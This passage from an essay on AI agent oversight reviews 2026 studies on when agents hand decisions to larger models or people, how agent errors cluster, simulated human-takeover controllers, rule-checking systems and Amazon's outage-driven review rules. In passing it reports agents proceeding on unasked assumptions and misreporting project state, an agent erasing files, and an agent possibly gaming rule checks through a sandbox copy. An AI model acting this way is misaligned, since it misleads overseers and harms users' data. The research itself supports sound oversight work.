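| Switch between the rules | 4.81 | 4.83 |

When all details were heavily scrambled, switching reduced the cost by 18% compared with always using the estimates. Across a larger set of tests, using the estimates usually worked better when the scrambling was mild and the experts had plenty of time, while sending unfamiliar cases to people usually worked better when the scrambling was heavy. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in a later paper with the same title, therefore argue that a system in a changing environment should let uncertainty determine which of these rules it uses.

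This result directly supports friction that rises with unfamiliarity, but the test was favourable to it. Randomly scrambled applications look odd, and the system caught nearly all of the heavily scrambled ones. An application from a fraudster who copied honest applicants would look familiar. The experts were simulated with formulas that had preset error rates, so the result doesn't show that real people handle unfamiliar applications better than the model does.

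The rule that determines who handles a case can be wrong. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* applies conformal prediction to the decision to hand over, so that cases where this decision is uncertain can be flagged.

### Handing single steps to a larger model

KnowNo has to score every action the robot might take, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and it needs a person on call. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements. Its agent uses a small, cheap model by default and passes individual steps to a large one.

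At each step, the small model first reasons about the situation and then, in a separate call, names an action. The program measures how unsure the model was while writing that action:

uncertainty = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token)

*L* is the number of tokens in the action. If an action has four tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 90%, the score is 0.11. If it gave one of them only 20% and the other three 90%, the score rises to 0.48. When the score exceeds the threshold, the program discards the action. The large model then reasons about the situation from scratch, and the agent takes the action that the large model chooses.

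Piatrashyn and colleagues measured uncertainty over the action because it distinguished right steps from wrong ones better than uncertainty over the reasoning did. On 2,411 steps labeled by GPT-5.2, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for actions and 0.60 to 0.68 for reasoning. To set the threshold, they ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the value at which it would have handed over to the large model about five times per task.

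The agent attempted 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. The small model was Qwen3-80B and the large one was GPT-5.2.

| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 68.3% | $9 |
| Small model, with random steps passed to the large one | 77.0% | $14 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps passed to the large one | 80.8% | $16 |
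| Large model | 78.3% | $45 |

The agent matched the large model for about a third of the cost while handing over only about 15% of steps. Its small lead over the large model could be due to chance. Handing over random steps achieved about 70% of the same improvement, so most of the benefit came from having some help rather than from choosing when to get it. Still, choosing steps by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random in every pairing of models tested.

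The agent did less well in MiniGrid, where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The small model completed 85.5% of these tasks alone and 95% with help on uncertain steps, but GPT-5.2 completed 99%. Evidently, the small model made some of its mistakes on steps that weren't identified as uncertain.

The timing of handovers would also be a problem for an agent that can do lasting damage. In ALFWorld, most handovers came late in a task, because the small model's uncertainty grew as it got more lost.

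### Handing over the rest of the task

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. A small model starts each task. If the small model seems likely to fail, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task.

The signal comes from the small model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes on the way to its output. Wang and colleagues first let the small model attempt a set of practice tasks and stored its hidden states, along with whether each attempt succeeded. During a new task, the program compares the current state with that store:

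uncertainty = (distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)²

The score is high when the current state looks more like the failures. Computing it requires no extra run of the model, because the model produces its hidden states anyway.

LEASH has two gates. One scores the request and the opening screen before the agent acts, to catch tasks that are ambiguous or beyond the small model. The other scores each action the agent takes, to catch tasks that are going wrong.

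A company sets the gates by choosing what share of tasks to hand over. Suppose it wants to hand over half of them, with 20% going at the start. The second gate must then catch

(0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 37.5%

of the tasks that pass the first. The program finds the highest score in each practice run and sets the threshold so that 37.5% of those runs exceed it. It can't simply use the scores of individual steps, because one high score is enough to trigger a handover. If 5% of steps exceeded the threshold independently, 64% of 20-step tasks would trigger it.

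After the handover, the small model continues as an observer. Every three steps, it reads what Opus 5 has done and proposes its own next action. If its hidden state while doing so is similar enough to those from its past failures, the program cancels Opus 5's pending action and makes Opus 5 think again with more effort.

Wang and colleagues tested four small models on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. The table compares LEASH with handing over the same share of tasks at random.

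| Small model | Alone | Random handover | LEASH | Tasks handed over | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% | $0.36 |

Opus 5 completed 72.9% of the tasks by itself, at $0.51 each. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH matched that rate for 19% less, and the other three combinations fell 3 to 7 points short. The savings are smaller than ReDAct's because LEASH hands over much more of the work to Opus 5 and also uses it to plan each task and check progress.

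Only part of LEASH's advantage comes from choosing the right tasks to hand over. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it completed 67.9% of tasks without the observer, so the observer's second look at Opus 5's actions accounted for about half of its 12-point lead over random handover. The second gate's signal predicted only weakly whether the current part of a task would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.6 in the two models for which Wang and colleagues report it. The timing of handovers still mattered on the tasks that LEASH handed over most often. It completed 64.6% of them at $0.67 each, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 when Wang and colleagues shuffled the moment of handover.

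Neither system has been tested in an environment that differs from the one in which its threshold was set. LEASH could have trouble there because its score is the difference between two distances, one to stored successes and one to stored failures, which doesn't directly measure unfamiliarity. A screen unlike anything in the store is far from both, so its score could be high or low. Pearson's system would catch such a case by returning an empty set.

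The other feature is the quota. If the small model starts failing at everything on a new server, a threshold set on the old one may correctly send more tasks to Opus 5. But if the company resets the threshold using tasks from the new server, the share handed over returns to 50%, even though the small model now needs help with nearly all of them. The quota controls spending, but it doesn't let the number of handovers rise with the number of likely errors, as the cost rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju would.

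### Whether agents ask people at the right time

ReDAct and LEASH take the decision to escalate away from the model, whereas many products leave it to the model. Claude Code, for instance, has a tool for asking the user questions, and the model decides when to call it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well models use a tool for asking questions. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop was. Another was about schools in northern California but named schools in the south. The agent could question a simulated person, played by a language model, which supplied a missing detail only if the question targeted that detail. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant.

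Agents couldn't find most of the gaps by reading the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. This is another reason to let an agent explore its environment before it asks.

The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every detail supplied and then with missing details available only on request.

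| Model | Database tasks solved | Missing details it asked about | Coding tasks solved | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 23% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 35% |

These falls look worse than the models' judgment alone would suggest, because an agent had to recover every missing detail to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four details would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Still, most models asked about fewer than half of the missing details and filled in the rest with assumptions.

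The models also went wrong in different ways. The two GPT models usually started work without asking questions. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at asking questions on database tasks but the worst on coding tasks, where only 26% of its questions were relevant. So a company can't assume that a model that asks good questions in one kind of work will do so in another. Training may help, because when Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about real gaps, its improvement on one kind of task carried over to the other.

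Matsnev found the same unevenness when agents had to ask for clarification once their reported uncertainty about the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached a set level. At a level of 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests, such as one for a shirt of unspecified colour.

No single level suited every model. On household tasks, raising the level from 0.25 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 62% to 4%. The same change improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp. It still asked about incomplete requests 98% of the time, and the share of its questions that were justified rose from 55% to 80%.

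Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks either. Agents completed 28.6% of tasks when they reported a single confidence number and 27.0% when they also reported their uncertainty about the request, averaged over five models and five sets of tasks. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 93% of the incomplete household requests at a level of 0.5, but completed only 23% of its household tasks, compared with 54% under the simpler prompt. Each combination of model and task set had only 100 tasks, so the small differences may be due to chance, but DeepSeek's drop is too large to dismiss. Having a separate program decide when to ask, as in KnowNo, would leave the agent's reasoning free for the task.

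### A stronger model or a person

Asking a stronger model costs less than asking an engineer. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute question costs $10, about 20 times the price of running Opus 5 on an entire OSWorld task. A model is also available while the engineer is asleep.

A stronger model can't supply information that only the user has, such as how short a pit stop they had in mind. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking. This dependence on the user limits LEASH's first gate. If a request is ambiguous and Opus 5 can't ask the user about it, the handover only replaces a weak model's guess with a strong model's guess.

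The stronger model may also fail on tasks that are hard for the small model. In LEASH, Opus 5 working alone completed 74.5% of the handed-over tasks on which the small model, as observer, raised no further alarm, but only 51.6% of the 31 tasks on which it raised one. Making Opus 5 think again seemed to help, since LEASH completed 20 of those 31 tasks with the observer and 15 without it, although the sample is small and other differences between the runs may have contributed. Wang and colleagues note that their rule for choosing tasks is optimal only if the benefit of handing over grows with the small model's uncertainty, which may not be true when tasks are hard for both models.

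In an unfamiliar environment, the model that is usually stronger can perform worse. When Piatrashyn and colleagues hid most of the MiniGrid map from the agent, Qwen3-80B completed 63% of tasks, while Qwen3-480B, one of the large models in their main experiment, completed 21.5%. Escalating from the smaller model to the larger one would have cost more and led to worse decisions. A company should therefore test both models on a sample from the new environment before letting one take over from the other.

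A person's mistakes are more likely to be independent of the model's, but none of these experiments measured that. KnowNo assumes that the person answers correctly, Pearson's experts were simulated, and a language model answered the questions in *HiL-Bench*.

How much a person can help also depends on what the agent tells them. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow an uncertainty signal from the model that produces it to the person who acts on it, and point out that later review can't restore information lost on the way. In their example, an employee asks an AI assistant whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules for buying laptops, and the policies it finds cover employees but contain little about contractors. A reviewer who receives only a low confidence score has to find that gap again, but could settle the question at once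 if told about it. KnowNo handles this well because it shows the person the actions the robot is choosing between.

In ReDAct, the agent carries out whatever the large model chooses, so the handover improves the decision without getting anyone's permission for the action. That is reasonable for moving a mug in a simulated kitchen. But if the deletion agent is about to erase the only copy of the customer records, a stronger model may be better at judging whether the records are obsolete, yet it has no more authority to erase them than the weaker one does.

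The reason for the agent's uncertainty should therefore determine where the decision goes. If the agent has met an unfamiliar kind of folder, a stronger model may recognize it as a pointer to live files. If the agent can't tell whether last year's invoices count as old, it should ask the engineer. Matsnev's two numbers could provide a simple way to automate this. The agent would send the decision to the stronger model when its confidence in the action is low, and to the engineer when its uncertainty about the request is high. An irreversible deletion should go to the engineer whatever the numbers are.

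## Tightening oversight after recent errors

Friction can also depend on an agent's recent record. If the deletion agent erased the wrong folder at 10:00, an engineer may want to check its next few commands, however confident the agent is. Under such a rule, each error raises the estimated risk of another, and oversight tightens. The estimate then falls while the agent works without incident, so oversight loosens again, whereas a hard spending cap stays the same whatever the agent's record. The rule doesn't need a confidence score, but a person or a monitoring system has to detect the errors.

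### An error rate that jumps and fades

The usual model for events that trigger more events is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use versions of it for aftershocks. The expected number of errors per hour at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

where *μ* is a baseline rate and the sum covers every past error, each at its own time *tᵢ*. The function *φ* gives the extra risk that an error still adds after some time has passed, and it shrinks as the error gets older.

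Suppose the deletion agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate by 0.35, and this increase halves every hour. The agent makes one error at 10:00 and another at 11:00.

| Time | Errors per hour | Chance of an error in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first error | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10:00, just after the first error | 0.45 | 30% |
| 11:00, just after the second error | 0.63 | 38% |
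| 12:00 | 0.36 | 25% |
| 13:00 | 0.23 | 18% |
| 14:00 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 16:00 | 0.12 | 11% |

If the engineer checks every command while the rate is above 0.2, the checks would last until 11:48 after the first error alone, and the second error extends them to 13:24.

The area under *φ*, about 0.5 here, is the average number of further errors that one error directly triggers. Those errors can trigger others, so each original error leads to about two errors in total, including itself. With an area of 0.8 the total would be five, and with an area of 1 or more the errors would tend to multiply without limit. This effect is probably stronger in some models than in others. In Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, for example, Grok-4.20 was far more likely than GPT-5.5 to follow one repeat of a failed approach with another.

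Errors can also cluster without triggering one another. The deletion agent may make three mistakes in an hour because the first one left a false statement in its notes, or because the server is full of folders it doesn't understand. A record of error times looks much the same in both cases. If the notes are the cause, restarting the agent with clean ones may easily solve the problem. If the folders are the cause, a restart won't help, and the risk stays high for as long as the agent works on that server, even after an hour without errors.

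### Do past errors predict new ones?

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's error history improves forecasts of its next error. It counts both state incidents, which are false beliefs or reports about the project, and action incidents, which are attempts to do something the agent's situation doesn't allow.

One coding agent in their data produced both kinds. It tried to read a script at the wrong path after a search had shown where the script was. Later it reported that a setup step for npm, which installs JavaScript packages, was missing, although it had inspected source code that contained the step.

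The session comes from AgentLogs, a collection of records of coding agents working on GitHub. Yan and colleagues labelled the incidents in 163 sessions from five software projects. They fitted their models on some of the sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. One model used the history of incidents, while a baseline model used only the project, the type of incident and how long the session had lasted.

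A second test used ODCV-Bench, which gives agents tasks whose goals conflict with their constraints. Its 950 runs included 9,017 decisions, 270 of which were failures. The records don't include a time for each step, so in this test the models predicted whether each decision would fail.

The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. A gain of 0.69 nats means the model gave that outcome twice the probability.

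| Prediction | Gain from using history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| When incidents happen (AgentLogs) | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they happen and of which type (AgentLogs) | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a decision fails (ODCV-Bench) | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but the gains are modest. The 10-nat gain over 52 incidents averages about 0.19 nats each, equivalent to the history model giving every incident a 21% higher probability. The ODCV-Bench gain averages about 0.14 nats per failure, or a 15% higher probability. History would be a useful addition to other signals, but an engineer couldn't use it to identify which command is about to go wrong.

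Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They selected the sessions, their labels are provisional, and an incident may have happened some time before anyone could have detected it. They had also tried other specifications before using the larger test set, and the intervals don't account for that or for mistakes in the labels. Unlike the formula above, the models they fitted to the logs use signed filters, which let an incident lower the predicted risk as well as raise it. Better forecasts therefore show that history helps predict incidents, but not that every error makes the next one more likely.

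The forecasts also do not show why errors cluster. The AgentLogs baseline accounts for differences between projects but not for differences in task difficulty within a project. A hard task would produce several errors close together even if none of them caused the others.

Experiments that plant errors give better evidence that early errors cause later ones. Yan and colleagues cite one in which putting wrong steps into a model's context made its later steps less accurate, in both small and large models. But the effect was absent in the tested models that reason before answering, and most current agents do reason first. Yan and colleagues also cite a study in which false statements faded as they passed from one agent to another.

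### A simulated supervisor

In the second part of their work, Yan and colleagues trained a program, called the controller, to supervise a simulated project. The project is always in one of two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with help from an AI and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In AI mode, an AI works alone with almost no checking. The controller chooses the work and the checking effort in human mode, and in both modes it chooses how urgently to switch to the other.

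Because the controller can't observe the true error rate, it keeps 20 running totals for each type of incident. The totals go up by one at every incident and then decay, some quickly and some slowly. The controller learns by trial and error which totals matter. Its score rises with the project's progress and final quality, and falls with operating costs, each switch and instability.

Yan and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on 4,096 simulated runs from each starting mode. Scores closer to zero are better, and the 90% intervals extend at most 0.4 on either side.

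| Supervisor | Starting in AI mode | Starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately optimal, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Controller with decaying memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Same controller without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI mode throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human mode throughout | – | −96.0 |

The controller with memory beat both fixed modes. Its score was closer to the always-human score than to the always-AI score because constant human control already worked fairly well. Staying in human mode gave the best final quality and the least instability, but cost the most. Without decaying memory, the controller started in human mode and did worse than a supervisor that never switched, even though it still had the incident count. A company that switches at the wrong times may therefore do worse than one that keeps a person in charge.

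The advantage also depended on the learning method, since the same memory didn't help two other standard methods. Of the eight combinations Yan and colleagues tried, only this one beat constant human control. The intervals cover chance variation between simulated runs but not between training runs, so a retrained controller might score differently.

The controller used much more human time when errors clustered more strongly. The middle two columns below follow from the simulator's settings, for an unchecked AI with unlimited time. Actual chains would be shorter because each run ends.

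| Strength of clustering | Incidents that one incident directly triggers | Total chain, including the first | Time in human mode, starting from AI mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.9% |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 2 | 46.4% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 0.75 | 4 | 73.6% |

When errors mostly came alone, the controller almost never called in a person, because a person who arrives after an isolated error has little left to prevent. Reacting to an error is worthwhile when errors tend to come in clusters.

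The fixed cost of human mode mattered about as much. When it rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the share of time spent in human mode fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that started in AI mode, and from 99.6% to 19.1% in runs that started in human mode. Incidents increased and final quality fell.

None of this measures whether human supervision prevents errors, because Yan and colleagues assumed in their simulator that it does. Checking effort runs from 0 to 1, and the simulator multiplies the extra risk from past incidents by one minus the effort. At full effort, an incident triggers no others, although baseline incidents continue. The nearest evidence they cite is a study in which outside feedback, including from people, helped models repair code, but the results depended on the feedback's quality. If real checking stopped only a fifth of triggered errors, the best policy might use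 far less human time.

The simulated supervisor also learns of every incident immediately. In the September case, the deletions took less than two minutes, and a takeover that began after someone noticed could not have saved most of the files. In the model, even an immediate alert doesn't guarantee a prompt takeover, because the controller sets only the rate of switching and the moment of the switch is random. At the highest rate, the average wait is a thirty-second of the project's length. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out, and they regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

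### Counting rejected proposals

An agent can also build up a record of errors before they do any damage. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks each change an AI agent proposes to a software project and saves it only if it satisfies every rule, such as whether each requirement links to part of the design. In one example, an agent tries to mark a feature as delivered without listing any tests for it. The system rejects the change and reports which rule was broken, and the agent adds the tests and tries again.

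Nidus records each rejection against the agent and calculates a friction score from the record. Two limits on the score define three levels of trust:

- Below the lower limit, the agent is unrestricted.
- Between the limits, it is supervised.
- At or above the upper limit, it is restricted and can't claim new features to work on.

Nidus recalculates the oversight level after every proposal and relaxes it after clean deliveries. Claude Code applies a simpler version, stopping an agent after repeated denials.

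Agents can also try a change on a temporary copy of the project, where a failure doesn't count against them. The score therefore sensibly penalises agents that submit work without testing it first. But an agent could use the copy to look for changes that satisfy the rules without being any good. Gorinevski notes that the rules don't block faults such as a slower program unless a rule describes them.

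A restricted agent could have trouble regaining its standing, because an agent that can't claim features has few opportunities to make clean deliveries. Unless old rejections expire or a person gives it other work, a single run of rejections could exclude it permanently.

The evidence is one system of 100,000 lines, Nidus itself, which agents from three model families built under its own rules. This shows that agents can complete a large project under such rules, but not that the levels of trust prevented any errors. Testing that would require comparing similar projects with and without the restrictions, and counting faults that the rules don't cover.

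### Amazon's "controlled friction"

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. The worst lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account details, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026).

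Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff that the site's availability had not been good. In a note reported by CNBC, he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping experience and wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

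NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that the tighter oversight would cover 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers. For 90 days, engineers would have to document each change to those systems and get two reviews before deploying it.

Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. That denial may be compatible with the 90-day reset, which requires two reviews for every change to certain systems, whether or not anyone used AI.

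The dispute matters for any rule that responds to past errors. If friction rises only after AI-related incidents, the people who classify incidents also decide when it rises. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone had removed that reference from the second. A check on AI-written code would also have missed the wiki error because, according to Amazon, a person acted on bad advice from the AI.

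Amazon also describes the outages as separate and unrelated. If so, the first didn't cause the others, and a Hawkes model would not explain the bad week. Extra reviews could still be justified if something else had made all changes riskier, such as engineers deploying more code than their colleagues could check.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published incident rates from before and after the reset. Even a fall in outages would be weak evidence that the reset worked, because a better week will probably follow an unusually bad one whatever the company does. Counting completed reviews wouldn't show whether it worked either. In a memo to Amazon's engineers that October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures because they are disconnected from what matters. Terkowitz favours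 long-term outcomes, but concedes that these are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends.

### Does approval make software changes safer?

Software companies required approval for changes long before they used AI agents. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has surveyed teams about the results. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years. One of their measures was the change failure rate, the share of changes that damage a service and need a fix.

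Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, deployed less often, took longer to get each change into use and were slower to recover from failures. Their changes failed no less often. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no clear difference to performance. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures, and teams with a formal approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

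These correlations are based on teams' self-reports. A company may introduce approvals because its changes keep failing, as Amazon reportedly did. Approvals would then look useless in a survey even if they had reduced a high failure rate to an average one. The surveys also predate coding agents, which can produce changes much faster than a team of people.

The results also depend on who approves a change. An outside manager who sees only a summary is unlikely to find a fault, but a colleague who works on the same system may recognise that a command relies on an old wiki page. Two reviews by such colleagues would be closer to the practice associated with good performance in DORA's surveys, while sign-off by a senior engineer from another team would be closer to the practice that wasn't.

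### When friction should fall again

A period without errors is informative only if it is long compared with the usual gap between them. If errors arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none over three times the average gap is about 5% (*e*⁻³). A team that had one severe incident a week would therefore have good evidence of improvement after three weeks without one. With one a month, it would need three months, so a 90-day rule suits systems that fail about that often. If an agent makes an error every ten hours, the team could lift the added restrictions after about 30 hours of work without an error.

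But a month without incidents may be a result of the checks. If reviewers stop every bad deletion, no files disappear, even though the agent may be as unreliable as before. A company should therefore count the errors in what the agent proposes, as Nidus does, as well as those that get through. If attentive reviewers rejected one proposal in 20 that month, they probably prevented incidents. The company has better grounds for relaxing the checks if they rejected none in several hundred.

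An organization can also relax oversight in stages. Amazon, for example, could have dropped the second review for a random half of its 335 systems and compared their failures with those of the other half. Severe outages may be too rare to give a clear answer within a few weeks, but the company could also have counted smaller faults, such as changes that engineers had to reverse.

Temporary rules tend to stay because whoever removes a check may be blamed for the next outage, while nobody in particular is blamed for slow work. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, the reason was simpler. Raising the penalty for switching made the controller stay longer in its starting mode, so runs that began under human control spent more time there. A fixed end date helps if the rule lapses unless someone presents evidence for renewing it.

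Slow approval can also create risks by encouraging engineers to combine changes. According to DORA's 2019 report, heavy approval processes lead teams to release larger batches less often. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault. If it releases them one at a time, it can expect about one failure a week and will know which change to undo. If it waits for a weekly approval and releases all 100 together, the release has a 63% chance of containing at least one fault. The expected number of faults is the same, but engineers have to search 100 changes for the cause, and undoing the release removes the good changes along with the bad. A company can avoid this by limiting batch size or telling reviewers to handle small changes first.

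Stricter review after an outage also slows the next repair. If the shop's checkout fails again while every change needs two reviews, the fix reaches customers only after both are done. Engineers should be able to restore a version that worked an hour ago without waiting for the second review.

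## Prices, budgets and rate limits on actions

A second review takes up an engineer's time and can delay an urgent repair. Prices, budgets and rate limits need no reviewer because a program counts the agent's actions or adds up the charges for them. Approval requests don't pile up, and nobody gets tired of answering them.

### Charging for uncertainty

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding good results, has a precise way to penalize uncertainty. Suppose an agent has records of past actions but can't experiment. It can use the records to learn a model that predicts what each action leads to, then practise inside that model. But the predictions are unreliable for actions that the records barely cover, so the agent may learn to choose the ones that the model wrongly predicts will earn high rewards.

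Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from each reward the agent earns in practice:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × *u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *u* estimates how wrong the model may be about the result, and *λ* sets the price of uncertainty. With made-up numbers, the penalty can reverse the deletion agent's choice:

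| Action | Reward | Uncertainty | Score if *λ* = 1 | Score if *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress familiar log files | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Delete an unfamiliar folder | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The agent deletes the folder at a price of 1 and compresses the logs at a price of 2, and its choice switches at 1.6. If both actions had an uncertainty of 3, no price would make the agent prefer compressing. A price steers an agent towards what it knows, so the price has little effect when every action is equally unfamiliar, unless the agent can also do nothing.

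Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised score is never higher than what the agent would really earn if *u* is always at least as large as the model's true error and *λ* is large enough. The required penalty can be large. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step and can earn at most 1 per step, their formula gives a *λ* of 99, so an estimated error of just 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward for that step. They had no error estimate that met the proof's condition, so in practice they set *u* to the amount of noise that the model predicted in its own results.

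That choice affects which commands are penalized. A penalty based on disagreement between several models applies only to unfamiliar commands, while one based on predicted noise also applies to familiar commands whose results vary. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments tried only predicted noise, and later researchers added measures based on disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement as the typical measure.

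### When a penalty helps and when it backfires

A large penalty can stop an agent from discovering a better option. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The agent had records showing that one machine paid out half the time, but no records of the other. With a large enough penalty, the agent played the familiar machine on all 100 turns, even when the other was better. Without a penalty, it tried the unknown machine and then kept to whichever paid more. It lost a little by doing this when the unknown machine was worse, and gained much more when it was better.

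The case for a high price on actions is stronger for an agent that deletes folders than for one that plays a slot machine, because a deleted folder may be gone for good, while a bad turn on the machine wastes only that turn. The exception is when the agent is deleting folders from a test copy.

Ni and colleagues also trained simulated robots from records. On 12 sets of records of walking, running and hopping robots, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a mild one and 57.4 with the strongest. Heavy penalties lowered scores most where the records showed poor behaviour, because they kept the agent close to that behaviour. But on one set for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which gave that version an advantage.

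Good results with a penalty may also have little to do with uncertainty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with a perfectly accurate one. The penalty then fell to zero, and the agents should have improved, but they failed completely on most tasks. They had trained on short runs, so they never acted from situations they reached only on a run's last step. Nothing corrected their value estimates for those situations, so some estimates became far too high, and the error spread to the estimates for everything that led there. The penalty had been suppressing this fault by accident. Scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that penalising uncertainty protects an agent from gaps in its knowledge.

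Engineers also use this method on real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes training robot controllers with a version of the penalty, which keeps them to actions whose outcomes the model predicts with confidence.

All these agents learned to respond to the price during training. If a company instead adds charges to a language model that has already been trained, the model may not economise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that stating the cost of errors hardly changed one model's choices. A budget works even if the model ignores charges, because a program refuses any action that would exceed the budget.

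### A budget in a simulated supply chain

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a budget on agents playing the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s. Four agents run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every agent decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case an agent owes but can't yet deliver costs 1.00. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

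That small rise can cause large swings. Suppose the retailer runs out, owes its customers 12 cases, and has 12 extra cases on the way. An agent that overlooks the cases in transit orders another 12 on top of the usual 8. The wholesaler receives an order for 20 and takes it as a sign that demand has more than doubled. If the wholesaler is short as well, it orders even more from the distributor. Customers are still buying 8 cases a week when all the beer arrives.

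The agents also created volatility themselves. Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with the same model, instructions and customer demand. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking its most common answer didn't help. A rule that tightened friction when customer demand became volatile would have had no effect in the runs with constant demand.

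Each agent had a fixed budget of twice the total customer demand over the game. Customers buy 144 cases over the 20 weeks, so if each case costs one unit, an agent could buy at most 288. The table gives the average total cost of the game and, for comparison, the effect of telling every agent the current customer demand instead of limiting its spending.

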